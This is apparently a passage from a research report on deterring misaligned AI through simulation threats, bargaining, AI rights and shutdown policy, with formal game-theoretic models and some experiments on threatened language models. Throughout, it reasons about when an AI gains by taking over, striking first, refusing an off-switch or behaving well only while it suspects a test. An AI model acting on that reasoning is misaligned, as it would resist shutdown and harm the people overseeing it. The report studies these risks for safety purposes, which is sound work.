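The last row comes from Nelson's attempt to formalise the idea, *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007). AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable explanation of what it observes and favours the shorter ones. In Nelson's puzzle, a coin toss decides whether Alice builds a friendly AI or Bob builds an AIXI by mistake. Alice promises that if she wins, her friendly AI will run an AIXI with the same inputs as Bob's would have had, and cut off its reward unless it treats people well. Taking over without regard for people is worth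 1 to the AIXI, and taking over but leaving them reasonable autonomy is worth 0.999. The AIXI therefore does better to leave people that autonomy if it thinks the probability that Alice won is more than one in a thousand.

Each extra bit in an explanation halves the probability AIXI gives it. The explanation in which Alice won can therefore be nearly ten bits longer than the other before the promise stops working, since 2^10 is 1,024. If it were 20 bits longer, AIXI would put the odds at about one in a million and ignore her. Nelson also found that the version of AIXI he was studying assigns no value to futures it can't compute, so it would disregard the case where Alice won unless her friendly AI stayed predictable. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the same agent would seek out futures it couldn't compute. A technical detail like the reward range could therefore decide whether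 the threat worked.

People also can't simulate every possible rogue AI, because there are too many goals one might have, but they may not need to. If the friendly AI picks rogue AIs at random, roughly in proportion to how likely people were to build each one, then an unusual AI is as rare in simulations as in reality, so its rarity doesn't change how likely it is to be in a simulation. However, the friendly AI might misjudge the proportions. If it simulated some type a hundred times too rarely, an AI of that type would have a credence of about 0.1 percent that it was in a simulation, instead of 11 percent. Running more copies would raise the figure again, provided the rogue AI counts copies the way Elga does.

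### Which goals the threat can reach

Nelson's proposal depends on the odd goal he chose for his rogue AI. A calculation done inside a simulation is still done, because real hardware carries it out, so the simulated copy has as much to lose as the real AI. An AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones. The threat would then give it no reason to hold back, because destroying people gets it more paperclips if it is real, and nothing it does affects the number of paperclips if it is simulated.

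Some writers argue that a simulated AI should ignore the threat on principle, whatever the simulators do to it, to help the real one win. That makes sense if both versions care only about the real world, but not for the calculating AI, whose goal either version can achieve.

The goal must also need only limited resources. Calculating four hundred decimal places might need one data centre, so *Pg* can be close to *Pb*. An AI that wants as many digits as possible can always use more hardware, and a simulation that people could afford to run might offer it very little. Such an AI could still lose little by sparing the Earth if it had the rest of the solar system, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The larger drawback for the AI is probably the risk that people would interfere or build a rival.

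Finally, the AI must be unable to tell that it is in the real world. Several car manufacturers once sold cars whose software cut pollution only when it detected an emissions test. An AI could likewise behave well wherever a simulation seemed possible, and attack once it had ruled one out. Defenders answer that a simulation need not be as detailed as reality, because a copy that has never experienced reality doesn't know how much detail to expect. The simulators could also edit its memory whenever it noticed a flaw. But the threat still requires that the real AI never see anything a simulation could not reproduce.

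### Nelson's six ways to fail

Nelson presented the idea as a possible last line of defence, and was frank about its prospects. *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a post on his blog, lists what could make an AI immune to it:

1. The AI destroys the world before it gets around to considering that it might be in a simulation.
2. It reasons in a way that wrongly rejects the possibility.
3. Its creators, who believe their own world is real, program it to assume the same.
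4. It came about through an evolutionary process that favoured acting as though the world were real.
5. It makes many simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments.

According to Nelson, the first four are in one sense failures of reasoning, because AIs in this position would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility of a simulation seriously. An AI that fails in one of these ways may still kill people, although Nelson later noted that if it changed its mind, it could recreate a world for human beings. The fifth is Dr. Evil's defence. The sixth seems the hardest to remedy, because an AI with such a goal has made no mistake that a better argument could correct.

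Nelson judged the chance of success "small" but not negligible. He thought people would have to be pretty lucky, but that the attempt might be worth making given the stakes. He gave no figure. To succeed, the AI must consider the argument in time, accept it, have a suitable goal, find no evidence that its world is real, and believe the promise. If each of these conditions had an independent one in three chance, all five would hold about once in 240 cases.

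In the comments on the same post, Michael Vassar said that people might be unable to commit themselves to running the simulations after they had won. He also pointed out that, for some AIs, a small chance of an infinite payoff in the real world could outweigh everything else. Nelson passed on a correspondent's worry that the AI might use more and more computing power to see whether its world ran out of it.

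### Simulators nobody has described

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a related idea called "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists anthropic capture among methods that limit what an AI can do, alongside sealing the AI off from the world. The method doesn't require anyone to promise anything. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that simulated worlds could greatly outnumber real ones, and an AI might apply that argument to itself.

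In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin tries to strengthen the effect by writing directly to AIs that people have already lost control of. He tells them that they are probably in a simulation that tests their benevolence, and that they will be switched off or suffer something worse if they fail. Turchin reasons that simulators would be especially interested in the creation of the first AI because it is a turning point in history. He adds that simulations may be nested, so an AI that escaped from one could never be sure that it had reached the real world. He estimates that benevolence would take less than 0.1 percent of an AI's resources.

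But simulators might want anything. Vassar made this point against Nelson too, arguing that an AI might find it was more likely to be in some other kind of simulation, where friendliness was not the best policy. Somebody could write an equally confident message saying that the simulators reward ruthlessness. If an AI thought simulators were equally likely to reward friendliness or ruthlessness, and by the same amount, the incentives would cancel out and it would do whatever suited it in the real world.

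Nelson's version is stronger than Turchin's here because Nelson specifies who would run the simulation, why, and what they would reward. The AI can check whether such people exist and whether they seem likely to keep their word. It has no comparable evidence about simulators in general.

### Refusing to respond to threats

A more general objection applies to every threat in this report. If an AI can reliably commit in advance to ignoring threats, even if it might later prefer to give in, people gain nothing by threatening it and may not bother if they can see this. A rogue AI could modify itself in this way before it first looked at the outside world, so people would find the commitment already in place when the friendly AI later simulated it. The AI would then have moved first inside their simulation, even though people made Nelson's promise decades earlier.

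Whether this helps the AI depends on how people respond. If they simulate only AIs that a threat might influence, an AI that has made itself immune can be sure it is real. *Pn* is then 1, and the AI succeeds with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.90 if it had given in. People can counter this by threatening immune AIs too, which means simulating them and ending those simulations. Immunity then makes no difference, and the AI's probability of success is again *Pb* × *Pn*, or about 0.88 in the earlier example.

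The threat to end a simulation if the AI misbehaves is hard to keep up. By the time people run the simulations, they have already survived and have nothing left to gain from deterrence. Ending a simulation is free, but they must first pay to run it, and they have little reason to pay to simulate an AI that they know will ignore the threat.

Decision theories differ on what the AI should do. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected consequences, given what it now believes, so an AI that thinks it may well be a copy may give in to the threat. An agent following updateless decision theory acts on the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its own situation. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as though it were settling the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other people's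 predictions of it. An AI following either of the last two theories takes into account that giving in to threats may attract them.

Suppose an AI gets 100 if nobody threatens it, 60 if it gives in to a threat, and 0 if it refuses and is punished. If everyone who makes threats first checks whether the AI would give in, an AI that always refuses gets 100, and one that gives in gets 60. If there is instead a 30 percent chance of meeting someone who threatens and punishes regardless, always refusing gets 70 on average and is still better. At 50 percent, it gets 50, and giving in is better. The two policies are equal at 40 percent. So both theories tell an AI to ignore only those threats that people would not have made if they had expected it to refuse.

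A rogue AI might not follow any of these theories. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, wrote in a 2024 discussion that he no longer fully endorsed it, although he still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew.

### The race to commit first

If people can gain by committing to a threat whatever the AI does, and the AI can gain by committing to refuse whatever people threaten, each side wants to commit first. The other side then does best to yield, because it can no longer change its opponent's choice. Writers on AI call this a commitment race. It resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

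Committing quickly is also dangerous because the side that commits first knows the least. An AI that commits in its first seconds may bind itself to refuse an arrangement that would have suited it well. If people commit now, when they know nothing about the AI's goals, they may bind themselves to punish an AI that could never have responded to the threat.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes ways out of this race. In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each will eventually act through a "program", a procedure that uses information about the other's program to decide what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Before then, each can commit to limits on its program, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare. Bargaining starts once each knows which program the other has chosen. If Alice has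 committed to demanding 50 percent of the resource and Bob 70 percent, their demands add up to more than the whole, and each falls back on its alternative, which may be conflict.

Programs can be conditional, so neither side has to choose between a rigid demand and surrender. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. An agent can also make some commitments now, for instance by handing later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, and leave the rest until it knows more.

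Closing a channel is the riskier option. If Alice can't yet commit to the program she wants, Bob may rush to lock in a high demand, hoping to influence her. She can remove his reason to rush by making sure she won't learn of his demand. An AI that refused to read about Nelson's promise would be doing much the same thing. But Bob can close his channel too, and both may then commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni does not assume that the two will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. He allows that they may have badly mistaken beliefs about each other until bargaining starts, so even very capable AIs could end up with incompatible demands.

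His model is less encouraging for people facing an AI than for two AIs facing each other. To simplify, he assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Future AIs might verify each other's commitments with tools that inspect their inner workings, but an AI has no such way to verify a promise people made in 2007 about what they would do in 2050.

### Threats and trades

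An AI that refuses all threats might still accept a good trade, so it matters whether a simulation scheme is a threat or a trade. By one test, the scheme is a threat if refusing it leaves the AI worse off than if people had made no plan at all. It is a trade if, compared with that same baseline, refusing leaves the AI no worse off and accepting leaves it better off.

By this test, Nelson's plan can be a trade, although he wrote of punishment. With the earlier figures, people have a 20 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of keeping their promise. Without a plan, the AI finishes its calculation only in the future where it takes over, so its chance of finishing across both futures is 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.792. If people make the promise and the AI cooperates, its chance is 0.8 × 0.90 in the future where it takes over plus 0.1 × 0.90 as a copy, which comes to 0.81. If it ignores the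 promise, its chance is still 0.792, because the copy that people shut down for disobeying would never have been run without the plan.

A small change makes this offer a threat. Suppose people were going to do the calculation anyway if they won, for their own reasons, but now promise to abandon it if their simulation shows that the AI would have attacked. Without that promise, the AI's goal had a 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2, or 99.2 percent, chance of success. If people are certain to keep the promise, the chance falls to 92 percent if the AI cooperates and 79.2 percent if it ignores the threat. Both are worse for the AI than if the promise had never been made, so it has good reason to be the kind of AI that nobody would bother to threaten this way.

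David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) presents the idea as a trade. He says he does not want to threaten young AIs and offers them only deals that are good by their own standards. If humanity survived, people would simulate AIs that might have taken over, and give the ones that spared humanity planets in the real universe. This also avoids the paperclip problem, because the paperclips would be real. An AI that values each planet equally would want at least nine planets for every one it gave up if it thought people had a 10 percent chance of winning, and about a million if it thought the chance was one in a million.

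Lucius Bushnaq replied to Matolcsi that an AI that wins could run simulations of its own, in which young AIs that attack people come to no harm, to restore its younger self's confidence. If people have a one in a thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations, the AI needs only about 100,000 to bring its younger self's credence that it is in a simulation run by people down to 1 percent. This is Elga's brain race, with the side more likely to win at an advantage. Matolcsi answered that running simulations would take relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to outbid the rewards people offer. He thought people would offer far more to save the Earth than an AI would to take it.

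Nate Soares of MIRI asked in the same discussion whether the survivors could offer the AI enough. If their chance of surviving were below 1 in 2^75 (about 4 × 10^22), the AI would not give up a single star even in exchange for their entire universe. He thought the chance could be that small if building a friendly AI was too hard for people, so that only a freak accident could have saved them. Matolcsi replied that Soares was counting only futures that split from ours at the last minute, and that many more split off today. They disagreed about how far humanity's success was still undecided, and the AI would have to judge that too.

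Wei Dai doubted that anyone today can make such a commitment. He compared it to a child shouting at his future self to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich, which the adult then ignores. Matolcsi thought the adult would agree if the child asked for only one part in a hundred million. Dai replied that future people who put every resource towards what they value most might find even that a real sacrifice. Another participant advised people to promise only to think the matter over carefully once they were safe. That is probably wise, but it leaves the AI to guess what they will decide. In the earlier example, the AI put the chance that they would keep Nelson's promise at 50 percent, and it would have attacked if it had put the chance below 40 percent.

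## When a threat makes an attack more likely

A failed threat of shutdown can make an AI more dangerous, whereas an AI that dismisses Nelson's promise is no more dangerous than before. An AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to disable them first. People who foresee this have a reason to switch it off sooner, which gives the AI more reason to attack early. Three formal models try to work out when this leads to a fight. Nobody has tested them on a real AI, and their payoffs are illustrative, so they are mainly useful for showing which features of a threat provoke an attack.

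### Room for a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of war on this idea in 1995, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to people and AI.

Two sides dispute resources worth 1. The first side would win a war with probability *p*, and the second would win otherwise. The winner takes the resources, but the war destroys a share *d* of them. The first side expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and the second expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If the odds are even and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

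The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war is 0.2 wide, equal to the amount the war would destroy. Uneven odds shift this range but don't eliminate it. For example, if an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects 0.24 from war and people expect 0.56, so both gain from any deal that gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44. But today's AI systems own nothing. In this model, an AI that gets nothing from the present arrangement gains by fighting if it has any chance of winning, unless people offer it a share.

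Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs pose little risk, and he thinks models of this kind don't apply to vastly stronger ones, just as they don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". A vastly stronger AI would have *p* close to 1 and *d* close to 0, which would leave almost no room for a deal. He considers the range in between wide, but AI could still pass through it in a year or two.

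### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides can settle only if they roughly agree on the odds. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot and each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 0.48 of the pot, and a deal is still possible. If each thinks it has a 65 percent chance, each wants at least 0.52. Their demands add up to 1.04, so no split satisfies both.

Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree unusually widely about who would win a war between them. Standard tests measure how many questions a model answers correctly, and nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of winning. People and AI have never fought a war, so there is no past case to learn from, and a weapon that kills people may do nothing to software. People may also be overconfident. Anyone who thinks an AI can only be an obedient tool will put the chance of a human victory at 1,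 and so offer at most 0.2 to an AI that expects 0.4. Either side may also bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody has a good estimate to compare it with.

A hidden kill switch creates the same problem. Suppose an AI thinks it has an even chance of winning, but a switch it doesn't know about raises people's real chance to 80 percent. People now want at least 0.64 and the AI wants at least 0.4, which again adds up to 1.04. If the AI had known about the switch and couldn't have weakened it, the AI would have settled for as little as 0.16.

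### Growing power and preventive war

Two sides that agree on their chances of winning may still fight if those chances are about to change. Suppose a pot is worth 1 every year for ten years, and a war would permanently reduce it by a fifth. People have an even chance of winning this year, but the AI is improving, and from next year people will have only a 10 percent chance. Fighting now is worth 0.4 a year to them, or 4 in total. If they wait, the AI might let them have the whole pot in the first year. After that, it would rather fight than give them more than 0.28 a year, so they can expect at most 1 + 9 × 0.28, or 3.52. They therefore do better to attack now.

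An even split every year would suit both sides better than war, and the AI might offer one sincerely. But nothing would hold the AI to the offer once it was stronger. If it foresees that people will attack for this reason, it may attack first.

Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Fearon later argued that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden shifts are more dangerous. Goldstein expects sudden shifts from AI, because some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew and because AIs may speed up their own development. He would cap the growth of their capabilities and limit their ability to improve other AIs.

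In his model, AIs are a single side that keeps getting stronger. But an AI that expects a successor with different goals may be getting weaker relative to everyone else, and may never have a better chance than it has today. People and the AI could then both believe that waiting would weaken their position, which would give each a reason to strike early.

### Why an off-switch is hard to bargain over

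Some deals are unstable because they change who would win a later fight. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage. He puts off-switches in the same category because an AI that agrees to one makes itself weaker.

If the AI has an even chance of winning a conflict and accepts a switch that cuts that chance to 10 percent, the least it would settle for falls from 0.4 to 0.08. People could then reopen any deal they had made with it. An AI that foresees this will refuse the switch, or ask for compensation that nobody could force people to keep providing. The AI would accept a less reliable switch more readily, but only because that switch would give people less power.

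This matters less for a switch that people install before the AI can resist, because they don't need its consent. The emergency shutoffs in the American bills could be in place that early. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's plan to put a receiver in every device would probably take years. A capable AI that already existed would see its chances of resisting shrink during that time, so it would have much the same motive to strike early as Israel had in 1981.

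### Missing limits on a fight

If fighting starts, Goldstein expects it to be hard to contain. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If one side fights a total war while the other fights a limited one, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. Fighting a limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

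Human enemies have often relied on conspicuous limits on fighting, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits are easier to keep when each side has something similar to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating limits artificially, for instance by publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard.

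A graduated shutdown could have a similar problem. The House bill would let officials start by slowing a model down, but an AI that sees no natural stopping point between a slowdown and deletion might treat the slowdown as the start of deletion. Operators could reduce this risk by announcing in advance what each step involves and what would end it.

### When both sides expect an attack

Salib and Goldstein start from a bleaker position in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Humans and the AI each choose between attacking and ignoring the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so it includes people shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

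| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

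The AI in the table expects people to shut it down whether or not it harms them, so threatening shutdown as a legal penalty for harming them gives it no new reason not to. Salib and Goldstein conclude that duties and sanctions alone would not deter an AI in this position.

The conclusion depends on Salib and Goldstein's assumption that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If the winner got only 2,500, perhaps because it lost the other side's labour, mutual peace would be an equilibrium too. Each side would then hold back if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and say they chose theirs because it is well known and the hardest to escape. The version with the smaller payoff seems closer to the present, since AI still needs people to run its power stations and make its chips.

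### A promise not to shut an AI down

An obvious response is to give AIs a legal right not to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein model this as people making the AI work for them but treating it somewhat better. If the AI obeys, its payoff is 1,500 and people's is 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to attacking, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer using its work to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

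This solution is fragile. If the reward for a surprise attack in the original game is 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is only 3,999 to divide when the AI obeys. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so no division satisfies both.

The AI would also find it hard to trust that people will respect the right. Everything the right gives the AI is something people would otherwise have, so they will be tempted to violate it. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they still can. An AI that sees this will expect an attack, which puts both sides back in the original game.

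### Trading instead of fighting

Salib and Goldstein propose a different set of rights, which would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a small contract like that, but not a general agreement never to attack, because the winner of a war could abolish the court.

In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. They say that if each side values later gains less than immediate ones, more trades would simply be needed, but more trades aren't always enough. If each trade is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, the total approaches a ceiling, which is above 5,000 only if that fraction is more than 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year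 away at about 80 percent of the same gain today, which a patient AI might well do.

The chance that trading will stop has a similar effect. An AI that expects its developer to retire it after two years of daily trades would earn only about 2,200. If it also expected people to be unprepared, it would do better to attack, even with contract rights.

Peace also doesn't become the only equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack should still attack first. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, an AI should cooperate when it thinks the chance that people will cooperate is greater than one in two. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to one in six. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous, so that later AIs have evidence that people mean to cooperate.

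The plan also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI better than people at everything might still hire them for work that would otherwise use up its scarcest resource. For example, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers, and which is short of chips, might pay people to look after its servers because robots would use chips it needs for the search. They concede that if the AI were short of electricity instead, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

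Critics could also object that an AI might spend its earnings on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with rights, such as reporting how they use their computing power and not improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would not let AIs copy themselves freely or keep all their activities private. An AI that broke these rules could be fined or banned from some markets, which is possible only once it has money and business to lose.

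They argue that these rights would be more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. An AI too strong to need trade would attack with or without rights ("We are dead either way"), and one of moderate power would almost certainly attack without them. The second claim comes from the original table. If peace was already reasonably likely, as in the milder game, giving an AI the means to grow rich could turn a manageable opponent into a much stronger one.

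### The price of a standing risk

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, isolates the effect of shutdown itself. An AI earns a reward *r* in every time step in which it runs, and it values a reward one step later at a fraction *γ* of the same reward now. (Economists call *γ* a discount factor.) In each step, there is a probability *h* that people will permanently shut it down. If the AI complies, its expected total is

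*r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *h*)).

It can instead take over, which means giving up the first step's reward and paying a cost *K*, but then running forever. That is worth

*γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *K*.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each step, complying is worth 50.25*r* to the AI, where *r* is its reward per step. A successful takeover is worth 99*r* minus its cost, so the AI does better by taking over unless that cost exceeds 48.75*r*. If the risk rises to 10 percent, complying is worth only 9.2*r*, and the AI would accept a cost of almost 90*r*.

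By contrast, a short-sighted AI with a discount factor of 0.5 does better to comply even if takeover is free and it faces a 50 percent chance of shutdown in each step. The length of a step is arbitrary, so the shutdown risk matters only relative to the AI's impatience. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 values a reward 1 percent less if it has to wait one step. For that AI, a 1 percent shutdown risk per step roughly halves the value of complying, compared with no risk, and a 10 percent risk removes about nine-tenths of it.

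Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but his model is easy to extend to attempts that may fail. If the attempt itself causes the AI no losses but failure leaves it with nothing, trying is worth 99*r* times the chance of success. The AI should then try only if its chance of success is above about 51 percent when the shutdown risk is 1 percent, or above about 9 percent when the risk is 10 percent.

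The extension shows how a precaution can backfire. An AI with a 30 percent chance of success values an attack at 29.7*r*. When the shutdown risk is 1 percent, complying is worth more than that, so the AI complies. If nervous operators raise the risk to 5 percent, the value of complying falls to 16.8*r* and the AI attacks, even though its capabilities and goals haven't changed.

Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, no stable peace is possible, because people who know this will shut it down first. This assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, which is optimistic when people can't read the AI's goals. To make the AI worse off if it attacks, Saklakov looks mainly to alignment, meaning an AI whose own goals count against harming people. He allows that controls could also work if they were strong enough to make a takeover harmful to the AI or likely to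 fail.

### Standing risks and conditional threats

In Saklakov's model, if people never shut down an AI that complies, complying is worth 100*r* to it, compared with 99*r* for a takeover that carried no penalty and was certain to succeed. The AI in his model takes over only to escape shutdown, so it has no reason to do so when complying carries no risk of shutdown.

A real AI might want more from a takeover than safety. Suppose success would also double its reward in every later step, making a successful takeover worth 198*r*. The table shows the chance of success above which the AI can expect more reward from attempting a takeover than from not attempting one, assuming as before that the attempt itself doesn't reduce its reward and that failure is worth nothing.

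| Risk of shutdown per step while the AI complies | Value of complying | Success chance needed if takeover brings only safety | Success chance needed if takeover also doubles the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100*r* | An attempt never pays | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 92% | 46% |
| 1% | 50.25*r* | 51% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.2*r* | 9% | 5% |

Now suppose a kill switch would stop 70 percent of takeover attempts. In the last column, an attempt with a 30 percent chance of success is worth 59.4*r*. If people use the switch only against attempted takeovers, complying is worth 100*r*, so the AI complies. If there is also a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each step whatever the AI does, complying is worth only 50.25*r*, so it attacks, even though the switch is just as reliable.

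People can create a standing risk without meaning to. If a monitoring system mistakes innocent behaviour for a takeover attempt once in every hundred steps, the AI faces the 1 percent risk in the table, even though the official policy is to punish only real attempts. Routine replacement also creates a standing risk, as does the possibility that a government might ban the AI for unrelated reasons. Rewording the threat would not help with any of these. Operators could reduce the risk by requiring a second check before a permanent shutdown, or by committing to a minimum period of service.

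A kill switch works better as a brake if people use it early, on weak evidence, but they will then sometimes shut down a harmless system, which makes the switch less effective as a threat. Temporary pauses are a good compromise. In Saklakov's model, a safe and patient AI loses less than 10*r* out of 100*r* when it misses ten steps, while a permanent shutdown takes away everything it still expects. Operators can therefore tolerate a good many false alarms if each leads only to a short pause and the AI expects to resume afterwards.

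### Paying an AI to cooperate

To some extent, an offer can replace a threat. Take an AI that faces a 1 percent shutdown risk, seeks only safety and has a 60 percent chance of taking over. Trying is worth 59.4*r* and complying 50.25*r*, so it attacks. Any of three changes would be just enough to stop it:

- a better switch, which cuts its chance of success to below 51 percent
- a payment that raises its reward by a little over 18 percent for as long as it complies
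- a cut in the standing shutdown risk from 1 percent to just below 0.7 percent

The third may be the cheapest, since it requires neither new hardware nor a budget.

Without an off-switch, people would have to offer an AI much more to keep it compliant, almost doubling its reward if it were certain to succeed. A threat alone may not work at all, as Salib and Goldstein's first game illustrates. They therefore treat threats and offers as complements. Even an off-switch that works only some of the time would give an AI that already benefits from peace more to lose from war, as would a system that could cripple production of advanced chips in an emergency.

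Computing power is the obvious compensation to offer an AI, but it could make the AI more dangerous by shifting power towards it. Money that the AI can direct to some outside purpose seems safer, if such spending would serve its goals. People should also avoid compensating the AI for restraint alone. If the compensation rises with the AI's chance of a successful takeover, the AI has a reason to improve that chance. Compensating it for useful work, or for revealing that its goals differ from people's, does not have this drawback.

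### Preserving retired models

Anthropic has made one offer of this general kind. In November 2025, it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before retiring them. In early 2026, it also kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users.

Stored weights do nothing until someone runs them, so a commitment to store them is worth something to an AI with a goal only if it might be run again in circumstances where it could make progress. Suppose an AI puts the chance of this at 20 percent and values a prompt and safe revival at 100*r*. Shutdown is then worth 20*r* to it instead of nothing. With a 10 percent shutdown risk, the value of complying rises from 9.2*r* to 27.3*r*. If a failed takeover still leaves the AI with nothing, it now needs a 28 percent chance of success before it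 will attack, up from 9 percent.

That improvement disappears if the promise also covers AIs that attack and fail. A failed attempt is then worth 20*r* too, and the chance of success needed drops back to 9 percent. Preserving every model may still be right for other reasons. But to influence an AI's choice, its developer would have to treat well-behaved models better, for example by keeping every model's weights but promising revival only to models that had cooperated.

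### Whether the promises would be credible

Storing weights costs a large developer very little, so an AI has some reason to believe a promise to keep its weights. Running an old model for years is much more expensive, and a company with no further use for the model may decide not to. A company's promise can also fail if the company goes bankrupt or a government orders it to delete the model. A trustee with its own copy of the weights and enough money to run them would protect the AI against the company's bankruptcy, but not against a government order.

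Salib and Goldstein distinguish between rights by whether people gain from respecting them. People have little reason to keep a promise that only burdens them, but they may keep trading because they benefit. An AI that receives computing time for each piece of work also risks only one instalment at a time. It doesn't have to trust people to pay a large debt many years later, when they may no longer need its help.

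AIs could still worry that a later government would tax away their earnings. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few countries tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because doing so would drive away useful trade. The comparison is reasonable, but a foreign company can usually take its business elsewhere and ask its own government for help, and an AI might not be able to do either.

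Salib and Goldstein expect people to override AI rights after a sufficiently frightening attack, and they offer this as reassurance that granting the rights too early would not be a serious mistake. But it also means that if one AI commits such an attack, another could lose everything it had earned by cooperating. This adds a lasting risk that an AI can't remove by behaving well.

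## How tested AI models respond to threats

Formal models of conflict assume that an AI notices threats, values its own continuation, and holds back when a threat makes attacking not worth the risk. Researchers can test these assumptions on existing language models, which they can threaten thousands of times at little cost. Most experiments so far had other purposes, though, such as improving answers or testing whether a model would misbehave under pressure. Very few let the model avoid the penalty by behaving well, as a deterrent threat must.

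### Threats and exam questions

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested this claim on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They asked each model 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, repeating each question 25 times under each of nine conditions. In one condition, the model saw only the question. In others, the prompt added a threat to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, or promised a tip of up to a trillion dollars. The condition closest to a kill switch included an email in which one person told another that they would have to shut the model down and replace it unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials.

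Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Testing eight prompts on five models gave 40 comparisons with the bare question for each question set. Five were statistically significant for the science questions and ten for the engineering questions, when chance alone would produce about two per set. All but one of the 15 involved the Gemini models. The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because they engaged with the email instead of answering the question. Accuracy on some individual questions rose or fell by more than 30 percentage points, but chance could produce swings that large across thousands of comparisons with only 25 trials in each.

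The Gemini models evidently noticed the email, so a model can notice a threat without responding as intended. But accuracy is a poor measure of motivation, because a threat gives a model no new knowledge and can raise its score only if it was not already doing its best. The models tested are also several generations old. The experiment does not show whether a threat would stop a model from doing something it could easily do.

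### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each player announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

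Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that involved tactical nuclear use or a more severe action. Counter-escalation was more common. The models sometimes fought less fiercely, but none chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing badly. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

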